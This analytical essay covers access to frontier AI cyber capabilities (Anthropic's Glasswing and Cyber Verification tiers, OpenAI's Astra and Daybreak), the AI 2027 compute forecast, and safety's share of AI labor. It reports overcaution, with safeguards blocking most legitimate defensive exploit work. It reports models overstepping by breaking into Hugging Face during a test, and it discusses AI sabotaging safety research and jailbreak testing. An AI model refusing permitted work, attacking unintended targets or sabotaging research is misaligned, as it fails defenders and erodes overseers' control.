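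All 11 outside partners named in April were American. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early, but most foreign authorities had to wait. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access in June, eight weeks after the launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The telecommunications company BT then became the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Two days after that article appeared, the export order barred foreign nationals from the newer model. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a later version, Mythos 5.1, as open only to selected American organizations until October.

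Small open-source projects benefited from the AI labor, but most had no control over it. Anthropic scanned many of them for free and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. However, Anthropic decided what to scan, and the maintainers received a list of urgent problems to fix in their spare time. A maintainer who could direct the model might have asked it to write and test patches first.

Anthropic began to widen access in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, including by patching it. The company also let its large business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes the model much harder to misuse. This is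 a promising way to share AI labor without giving customers direct access to the model, though it works only for tasks the developer has already turned into a product.

### Access at the end of 2026

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate program that had loosened restrictions on its weaker models for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models still block most security work. Approved users can get fewer restrictions, and access to Mythos, at one of three levels. The limits and review times come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

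| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks, building attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | 25 | None |

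This is a large improvement for defenders. An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer with a paid Claude subscription can now apply to use Mythos and may hear back within two days. In April, their best chance of access was a special program for open-source maintainers.

Defense Access, the most widely available level, is still quite restrictive. In one test of 50 security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 at that level, according to The Hacker News. At the Red Team level it blocked none and completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Defenders whose work resembles an attack, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous, may therefore need Red Team access, which has a longer wait.

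Anthropic also sets conditions that will suit some defenders better than others. It generally keeps participants' data so that it can look for misuse, and from December 15 it will require stronger login security even for Defense Access. Security firms need separate approval for client work, and they are not yet allowed to offer products that let customers give the model their own instructions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

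Anthropic and US officials still jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the top level, and existing Glasswing members are moving into it. A power company outside the US that wants to run the most realistic attacks on its own grid therefore depends on a review that includes the US government, though it can apply for the lower levels without that review.

Anthropic also has models that outside defenders cannot use at all. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased research model that, over several months, found critical flaws in widely used software and built working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The owners of other software have to wait for Anthropic to run the model on their code. Open-source projects can now sign up for free scans by Anthropic's strongest models,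 but *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the service sends them the model's findings without human review. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

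## Astra: levels of access to a model's security skills

Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra widely but blocked most customers from using its strongest security skills. Defenders without approval could buy as much of Astra's labor as they could afford, but they could not use it for some of the work that defenders need most.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of those skills. In one, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work without advice. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. That copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the released version in another 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra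 solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

### How one model can have several levels of access

OpenAI can give users different levels of access to the same model because much of the blocking happens outside the model. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some requests, but separate software also checks the user's prompts, the model's output and the model's internal activity, and can stop an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI can relax these checks for accounts it trusts and apply a stricter setting to accounts it considers risky.

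OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two levels of access for security professionals in August, a few weeks before Astra's release. Daybreak Blue removed the outside checks on security work from GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the refusals Sol had learned in training. OpenAI recommended it to most defenders, for jobs such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refused less and had extra training in finding and exploiting flaws.

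The two levels differed most on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for the public and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The previous model for approved researchers, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and some of those researchers complained that it kept refusing requests.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra in stages. General users would get the model with all its safeguards on. A small group of testers would get its advanced security skills first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them.

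### Who had access by December

Three months later, most Blue users were still waiting for Astra with fewer refusals. In early December, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* stated that both Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra kept their standard safeguards under Blue. However, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI was letting more organizations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Blue. Other Blue users who wanted fewer refusals had to use the cheaper GPT-6 Sol.

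Organizations with Daybreak Red could run both versions of Astra with fewer refusals. In November, OpenAI also gave selected Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. Researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers within weeks, but at the end of the month Red customers still needed separate approval to use it.

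Individuals can apply only for Blue, and Red is limited to organizations. Individual applicants must be at least 18, verify their identity, pay for a subscription and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI does not offer the program in every region. Companies may have to pass a business identity check and can use Daybreak only for their own security work. OpenAI tells customers that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access.

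Defenders who do get approval may pay very little. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion over six months to subsidized access, training and technical support, ten times the value of the Glasswing credits. It gave priority to the kinds of small defenders that Glasswing mostly missed: American water systems, power companies, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and help, which some teams used to find and patch flaws without interrupting water service.

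If the whole $1 billion paid for compute at cost, it would be 4% of the $25 billion that OpenAI's 2026 budget implies for six months. The real share must be smaller, since some of the money pays for training and support. Applicants also cannot count on this money, because OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

A defender without approval can also hire an approved company. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike can use the models to protect their customers, but the customers do not get direct access. This arrangement is more useful to a bank that already pays for outside security than to a volunteer.

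OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a project for volunteer maintainers that checks flaws and tests patches before the maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 open-source projects, 1,885 issues, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the flaws that Anthropic's open-source scan found. The two projects ran for different lengths of time, so their totals are not directly comparable, but a tested patch leaves a maintainer with much less work than a bug report does.

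### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safety checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity". They might also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially long-running agent tasks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

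Hugging Face had run into this problem in July, while OpenAI's models were attacking it. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused, and it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

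The refusal rates that OpenAI published for Astra do not measure how often it refuses legitimate security work. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to trick a model into giving forbidden help, so the model should refuse every request in such a test, and one that refused everybody would score 100%. The comparison with Sol may also make Astra look better than it is. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which were therefore likely to do worse.

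Suppose Astra receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. At a rate of 91.5%, it refuses about 92 of the attackers' requests. That rate doesn't measure how many of the 9,900 legitimate requests it also refuses, which could be 99 (1%) or 1,980 (20%).

OpenAI's tests of useful defensive tasks are much better evidence. One set required proof-of-concept exploits, which are small working attacks that show whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with the Blue settings. Since the model was otherwise the same, the standard safeguards must have stopped about nine in ten of them. On red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it), the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analyzing and patching flaws.

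OpenAI chose these tasks itself, so the results do not show how often real defenders are blocked. It also restricts exploits deliberately, because a criminal can use one as easily as a defender can. But Glasswing's partners and the open-source maintainers had too few people to check which flaws were real, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. An unapproved team can therefore get a long list of possible flaws from Astra but very little help proving which ones matter.

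GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as restricted for the public. It completed 5% of the exploit tasks with standard safeguards and 90% with Blue. A Blue user who switched from Sol to the stronger Astra in the autumn therefore lost permission for most of this work, unless OpenAI had included them in its early testing.

For biology, OpenAI does report wrongful refusals directly. Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice Sol's 1.1%, but responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests, up from 94.3%. That seems a reasonable trade-off. The figures cover only refusals the model learned in training, so checks outside the model may block a biologist's requests as well.

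### Open-weight models as a fallback

A defender whom OpenAI turns away can use an open-weight model instead, but in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that such models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On a broad index of abilities, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from January to May 2026.

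These estimates compare open-weight models with released closed models, and the lag behind the strongest models inside the companies is longer. But they also don't account for refusals. If Astra won't write an exploit for an unapproved defender, an open model that is six months behind is the better tool for that job, as Hugging Face discovered.

Attackers can use the same open-weight models, and the developer cannot watch or shut down a copy that runs on someone else's chips. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models are also much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

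The table shows the main models that each group could use for security work in three months of 2026. It leaves out what attackers might get from closed models through jailbreaks or stolen accounts.

| Month | Defender with Daybreak Red | Defender with Daybreak Blue | Defender without approval | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, from the 10th | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards; GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 |
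| September, from the 3rd | GPT-5.6-Cyber; Astra's advanced skills for a few testers | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer refusals; Astra with standard safeguards | Astra with standard safeguards; GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 |
| Late November | Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals; GPT-6 Cyber for some | GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals; Astra with standard safeguards, or fewer refusals for some testers | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards; GLM 5.3 | GLM 5.3 |

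If the lag stays at six to seven months, attackers will get an open-weight model in March or April 2027 that hacks about as well as the September version of Astra. By early December, most Blue users had spent three months of that lead waiting for permission to use Astra's advanced skills. They had GPT-6 Sol to work with in the meantime, but defenders with Red access had a much larger advantage over attackers.

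### The argument for letting defenders go first

OpenAI argues, much as Anthropic does for Glasswing, that attackers will have similar models before long, so trusted defenders should get early access during what OpenAI calls the "defender's window". Google also lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity restrictions, according to Shao.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made the debate about restricting access outdated. This is right about the long run, since no approval system can keep a given level of skill from attackers for more than a few months. Those months are still useful if defenders install fixes during them, but they are easy to waste. With a 26-week lead, a water utility that needs 8 weeks for approval and training, and 6 weeks at the end to install its last patches, has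 only 12 weeks to look for flaws.

The main risk is that some approved users will be dishonest or careless. An employee could use the model on a system outside the approved work, or a criminal could steal an account with fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI includes both in its analysis of how people might misuse Astra.

This risk grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved organization has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of serious misuse by an insider or a thief. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 5% with 50 organizations and 86% with 2,000, which is roughly the number of organizations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved for Daybreak by September. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real cases would not be independent of one another, but a program large enough to reach most defenders will probably have some leaks.

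A leak from Daybreak would do less lasting harm than a leak of the model's weights, because OpenAI monitors accounts and can close them. The required security keys make theft harder, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Vetting can still go wrong. In the autumn, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. This protected the program, but any honest defenders among those owners also lost access.

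Fewer safeguards also increase the danger from the model itself. An agent that will build attacks may use them on the wrong target, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run such agents isolated from the open internet and sensitive systems. A large security firm can set that up easily, but a small utility may need some of the subsidized technical help to do it safely.

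## AI 2027: a forecast of who gets AI labor once AI does AI research

When OpenAI's leaders decided how much compute safety would get in 2023 and 2026, people still led most of the company's research. Competition for compute could become much fiercer once AI does that research. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much compute the scenario's leading company would have and how the company would divide it.

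### From the world's chips to AI workers

Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and more chips a factor of 1.65. Factories can make enough silicon, so the main limits are high-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins memory to processors.

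The leading company's share of this compute rises from around 5% to between 15% and 20%, because its growing revenue lets it rent and build more. Its own compute therefore grows 3.4-fold a year. The share of all compute held by users outside China and the big AI developers falls from 41% at the end of 2024 to 22% three years later, though these users end up with about six times as much compute.

The forecast divides the leading company's compute as follows.

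| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average compute in use, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

Running the AI researchers takes only 6% of the compute even when they do nearly all of the research. Adding more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments.

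The number of AI workers the company gets for that 6% depends on how fast it wants them to think. Dean imagines a future chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory that can move 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes are left for saved context, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. The chip has to move about 16 terabytes for every copy to write one token, and it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each.

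The company could instead spread the model over groups of ten chips, with only ten copies per group. The same thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but together they would produce a fifteenth as many tokens.

The forecast assumes a compromise between the two. In early 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, roughly 20 times the speed of human thought. By the end of the year, smaller and more efficient models let it run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. (The forecast's summary gives a larger figure, about a million copies at 50 times human speed.)

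Dean also guesses that in late 2027 alignment gets 3% of the compute used for generating data, running experiments and running AI researchers, down from 5% in 2024. Those three uses make up 63% of the company's compute, so alignment gets 1.9% of the total, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If the 3% also applies to the 600,000 AI copies, 18,000 of them do alignment research. From 2024 to late 2027, compute for alignment grows about 90-fold, while compute for the capabilities side of the same three uses grows about 150-fold.

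These last figures, on the division within the company, are the least reliable. Dean calls them a best guess, but considers the estimates of world compute and company shares informed, though uncertain.

### How the forecast compares with later measurements

Compute has grown at least as fast as AI 2027 predicted. The later figures in this table are Epoch AI's estimates, except for OpenAI's 2026 spending, which is the amount the company has committed to spend.

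| Quantity | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million running |
| Growth in world compute during 2025 | 2.1-fold | About threefold |
| Leading company's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10% to 15% (OpenAI) |
| Growth in leading company's compute | 3.4-fold a year | About fourfold a year (OpenAI, 2024 and 2025) |
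| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI) |

If quarterly sales of new compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the world will have bought roughly 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, a third more than the forecast. Revenue has also kept up. Dean expected the leading company to reach $50 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May.

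The division of compute looks less accurate. In the forecast, training runs use ten times as much compute as experiments in 2024, but Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. Some of the difference may come from different definitions of a training run. The forecast also has the leading company using only 30% of its compute to serve customers in 2025, when OpenAI used about half. A company with that much paying business gives up more revenue when it moves chips to research, which could slow the shift forecast for 2027.

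AI has advanced more slowly than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculated that progress had run at 58% to 66% of the predicted rate. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected slowing compute growth to delay it further, but by mid-2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

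If compute grows as forecast but AI abilities arrive later than forecast, the leading company will have more chips at the start of the critical period than it has in the scenario. That would make it more likely that there is enough AI labor in total, but it would not change what the company wants to do with that labor.

### How much AI labor OpenAI already uses for research

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that automating AI research is a public goal of every frontier developer. OpenAI reports its progress in *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI labor a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

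These agents were still mostly assistants. People chose the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

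OpenAI's AI research workforce was still far smaller than the one in the scenario. If 2,000 people work in its research organization, then at 3.1 agent workdays each they would keep an average of about 2,100 agents running around the clock. The leading company in AI 2027 has 300,000 copies in early 2027, a little over seven doublings more. OpenAI's internal use of coding agents was doubling about once a month in 2026, and at that rate it would reach 300,000 in late March 2027. The trend measures spending rather than the number of agents and will probably slow down, but the gap could still close sooner than its size suggests.

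OpenAI did not separate safety from capabilities in any of these figures. It argues, correctly, that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, but the company still has to assign it to that work.

### Why capabilities research is so hard to give up

A developer loses revenue when it moves chips away from serving customers. If it instead takes them from AI that improves AI, it loses the improvement and the discoveries the improved AI would have made.

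Suppose a company's AI researchers become 50% more productive every month if they all work on capabilities. After a year, they can do 130 times as much as at the start. If the company instead assigns a fifth of them to safety and the growth rate falls in proportion, to 40% a month, they can do only 57 times as much, less than half of what they could have done.

The same arithmetic gives the company a reason to postpone safety work. If it assigns a fifth of its labor to safety all year, it gets about 28 times as much safety work as its original workforce could do in a month. If it instead spent 11 months on capabilities and then put everyone on safety for the twelfth, it would get 86 times as much. But that work would come too late for the models it had built and used in the meantime, and the company would have to give up a month of capabilities work that would have brought its largest improvement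 yet.

A close competitor makes pausing harder. In AI 2027, AI speeds up AI research to 4 times its ordinary pace in early 2027, 10 times in the second quarter and 50 times in the third. A company that pauses for a month therefore gives up four months of ordinary progress at first, and more than four years of it by the third quarter.

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if companies grow faster as they get stronger, say from 2% to 4% to 8%, the leader pulls further ahead because it reaches each faster rate first. If two companies grew at the same constant rate, the ratio between them would stay the same. Companies that understand this will be reluctant to lose even a small lead. Cotra expects the leaders to be within about a month of each other when the critical period begins. The race for compute is also close, since Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold,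 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how easily an AI company finds other research uses for spare chips. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra to its more secure systems, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59.2% less compute, while other models used 17.2% more, an increase that offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute, so out of every 100 chips, 15 left Astra-class work and 13 went to training and experiments on other models.

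OpenAI concluded that when new controls are introduced, compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise." The data cover one kind of training in one week, and some of the work on other models may have been for safety. Still, stopping one dangerous use of compute does not by itself move that compute to defense.

### Cotra's prediction

Because of this competition, Cotra guessed that a company with 100,000 AI workers might put only 100 of them on safety. She thinks failing to redirect AI labor to safety is the most likely way for developers' safety plans to fail, unless developers make much firmer commitments than they have so far.

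Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had expected her to say instead that alignment would prove too hard for AI to help with. Cotra agreed that AI might deliberately do poor safety work while still helping with capabilities. But she thinks this is less likely, because she is fairly optimistic about getting useful work out of early AI systems that people don't fully trust.

She also doubts that a large company can change direction suddenly. A developer that plans to raise safety's share of its AI labor from 1% to 50% when the critical period begins would have to redesign most of its research in weeks. Wiblin added that a company could use up a short window just debating the decision. Cotra would prefer companies to raise the share gradually as their models improve. She also wants to know how they divide their staff, internal inference and fine-tuning (further training of existing models) between safety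 and capabilities.

OpenAI's refusals of its Superalignment team's requests fit Cotra's prediction. The shift of compute to safety in August 2026 counts against her prediction, though it took a serious accident to cause that shift. AI 2027 has 3% of the research going to alignment, which is more optimistic than Cotra's 0.1%, but in both cases at least 97% of the AI researchers are working on something else.

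### Whether a small share could be enough

An optimist can reply that a tiny share of an enormous workforce is still a lot of labor. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people by the end, so even Cotra's 100 AI workers would equal four such teams, and the 18,000 copies in AI 2027 would equal more than 700 teams, before counting their speed. Cotra says 100 might be more than the company had before.

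This is a good objection if safety only has to be solved once. Suppose solving it takes 800 researcher-years, so a hundred people would need eight years. If AI multiplied their labor by ten, they would finish in under ten months, within a 12-month critical period, and it would not matter how many other workers were improving capabilities.

But much safety work has to be redone for each new model, because new abilities create new ways to fail and make old tests less informative. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and produces one new generation of models a year. Making each generation safe takes 80 researcher-years, so the safety team keeps up. AI then multiplies safety labor by ten, to the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and capabilities labor by a thousand, to the equivalent of a million.

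A thousand times as much AI labor will not make model development a thousand times as fast, because experiments still take chips and time. The outcome depends on how much faster development becomes.

| Generations per year | Safety work needed, researcher-years | Safety work available, researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before AI does the research | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

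The safety researchers still keep up when there are 10 generations a year, although capabilities labor has grown a hundred times as much as theirs. They can do only a quarter of the work when there are 50. AI 2027 forecasts that research will go 10 times as fast in the second quarter of 2027 and 50 times as fast in the third, so a company could go from enough safety labor to far too little within a few months.

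The general condition is that

safety labor ≥ generations per year × safety work per generation

In the example, 1,000 researchers can handle at most 12 generations a year. To handle 50, they would have to cut the work on each one from 80 researcher-years to 20. They might manage this if most methods carry over from one model to the next. The work could also grow, because people find it harder to check a system that is smarter than they are.

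The calculation counts an AI doing safety research as equal to a human safety researcher. This holds only if the AI is about as good at safety research as at capabilities research, and any work it may have sabotaged can't be counted. The AI researchers also need chips for their experiments and enough people to check their results. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could verify them, and alignment researchers could run into the same problem.

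It also matters a great deal whether the company finishes the safety work on each generation before building the next. If it does, the 1,000 researchers limit it to 12 generations a year, so a company that wants to go faster has a selfish reason to move more labor to safety. If it doesn't, the unfinished work piles up, and models that nobody has properly checked help build the next ones.

### The middle stage of AI progress

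The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the share of effort that has to go to safety will rise as AI gets stronger, peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then fall. The share is fairly low for AI about as smart as people, because such AI would have trouble building a power base of its own or secretly running a leading research lab. It is probably low again for very strong superintelligence, because by then earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of building safe minds.

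This is also when capabilities research is most likely to get far ahead of safety research. While people do most of the work, neither can speed up very much, and very strong AI could probably automate both. Between those stages, AI may be superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others, and capabilities research has an advantage because it is easier to score. A simple test can show whether a program runs faster, but judging whether a design is safe may take something closer to philosophical competence.

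If he is right, an equal division of compute could still produce unequal progress. Suppose AI multiplies the output of each chip by 20 in capabilities research and by 5 in safety research. A company that splits its chips evenly between the two would get four times as much capabilities progress as safety progress. To get equal amounts of both, it would have to give safety 80% of the chips.

Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about where the peak lies. One reason it could come earlier is that companies may let AI of roughly human ability do safety research that later systems depend on, and mistakes or sabotage in that research could spread. In AI 2027, the middle stage is short. The company has a superhuman AI researcher in the third quarter of 2027 and superintelligence in the fourth, which leaves less time to move compute to safety than OpenAI's normal quarterly budget cycle would need.

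### A legal quota for safety

A legal minimum for safety work would let companies move labor to safety without falling behind domestic rivals or risking an antitrust suit. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that the law might require most compute to go to safety once AI begins to automate AI research. Cotra doubts that such a law would be easy to write or enforce, because someone has to decide what counts as safety research.

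The share of compute that counts as safety work in AI 2027 depends heavily on the definition. In late 2027, the leading company uses 1.9% of its compute for alignment research. If a law also counted monitoring, safety's share would rise to 5.9%. Almost all of the company's training runs by then refine an existing model, partly by teaching it to follow instructions and behave well. If the law counted half of that training as well, the share would be about 15%, but alignment researchers would have no more compute than before. Giving them 20% would take 3 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times what they have in the forecast.

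Enforcing a narrow definition would require inspectors who understand the research. Cotra imagines auditors asking each team leader what their team is working on, but she thinks governments lack people with the technical depth to do this.

AI labor may be somewhat easier to audit than human labor, because agents leave records of what they were asked to do. OpenAI already sorts its agents' output by type of work, such as designing experiments, writing code and analyzing results, using categories that Epoch AI developed. A regulator could require companies to also label each job's purpose, then check a random sample. Some work would still be hard to classify, but an inspector could at least detect a company that counted ordinary product work as alignment.

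Another option is to limit capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. Wiblin mentioned a rule against using most compute for AI improving itself. A company that reached the limit could use its remaining chips for safety, for its customers or for defenders outside, so officials would not have to judge whether each of those uses was safe or useful. They would have to define capabilities research, which is also difficult. The limit would also have to cover all the company's models, or the compute would move from one to another, as it did at OpenAI in August.

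Either rule would have to exist before the critical period, because few legislatures can pass a technical law within 12 months, let alone hire the people to enforce it. A government could start with a low quota that rises automatically as AI does more of the research. It might require 5% now, 10% once agents work ten hours for every human hour, and 30% once they also do most of the planning. To check the first threshold, the government would need only numbers like those OpenAI published in September. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to report their progress toward automated research.

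## A charitable funder's plan to buy AI labor

Charities that want more AI labor for defense can try to buy it without waiting for a legal quota. In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra described to 80,000 Hours how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, might do this. More than 80% of its grant money went to people's salaries. She thought that within a few years AI might do the work better than most of those people, and that most of the money should then be spent on renting chips or on API credits, which pay for the use of a developer's models over the internet.

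Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described the boldest version of the plan, in which the foundation keeps billions of dollars ready and spends them very quickly once the critical period begins. Cotra agreed that this might be the right thing to do. But the plan was one adviser's proposal, and the foundation had not adopted it. According to Wiblin, Cotra has since moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

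Part of the plan could start immediately. Cotra wanted the foundation to keep testing how much of its grantees' work AI could do, and to track its spending on AI for them separately. It was already buying ChatGPT subscriptions and API credits for many of them. If AI turned out to be especially good at mathematics, the foundation could fund more mathematical safety research, where each dollar would buy more work.

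Cotra expected developers to give safety only a tiny share of their own AI labor, so a few billion dollars from outside could add a lot. But she worried that developers might refuse to sell their best models or might charge more than a charity could pay.

### Whether the best models will be for sale

Competition gives a developer a strong reason to sell its best model. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and company B's scores 98. If A doesn't sell its model, customers can buy a nearly equal model from B, so A loses revenue and gains very little.

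Now suppose A's best model reaches 150 while B's is at 110. A can sell a weaker model that scores 115, keep most of its customers, and use the stronger one only for its own research. It also keeps its methods secret. Defenders can still buy the best model on the market, but it scores 35 points below A's best model.

Cotra bet that the first situation would hold when the critical period began, because the leading companies had no strong protection from competition. A funder could then buy AI labor if it could afford it. She was very unsure what would happen after that, since the leader's advantage could grow as AI sped up AI research.

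A leading AI company that stops selling AI labor gives up profits, and investors who expect quarterly earnings may object. Wiblin pointed out that the company could hardly reassure them by revealing its secret superintelligence, because the news would leak. But if its rivals were far behind and investment money covered its costs, the company's leaders might care more about the power a superintelligence would give them than about profits.

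Even though the race was close in 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market and OpenAI kept Astra's strongest security abilities from most customers. Competition therefore protects buyers less than Cotra's argument implies, at least for dangerous abilities. Some approved defenders got access to those abilities, so a funder may do better by helping its grantees get approved early than by offering more money later.

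Wiblin hoped that developers worried about AI's effects would welcome a funder with a plan for putting their compute to good use. Cotra was less sure, because some leaders might prefer to build up power for themselves and, more ordinarily, developers would be tempted to make products that people want to buy. Society spends little of its income on biodefense today, and cheap AI labor would not by itself make customers want more biodefense.

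### The lowest price a developer will accept

A developer that is willing to sell will want at least what the same chips would be worth to it in their best other use. This sets a floor under the price:

price floor = chip-hours per unit of work × value of a chip-hour in its best other use

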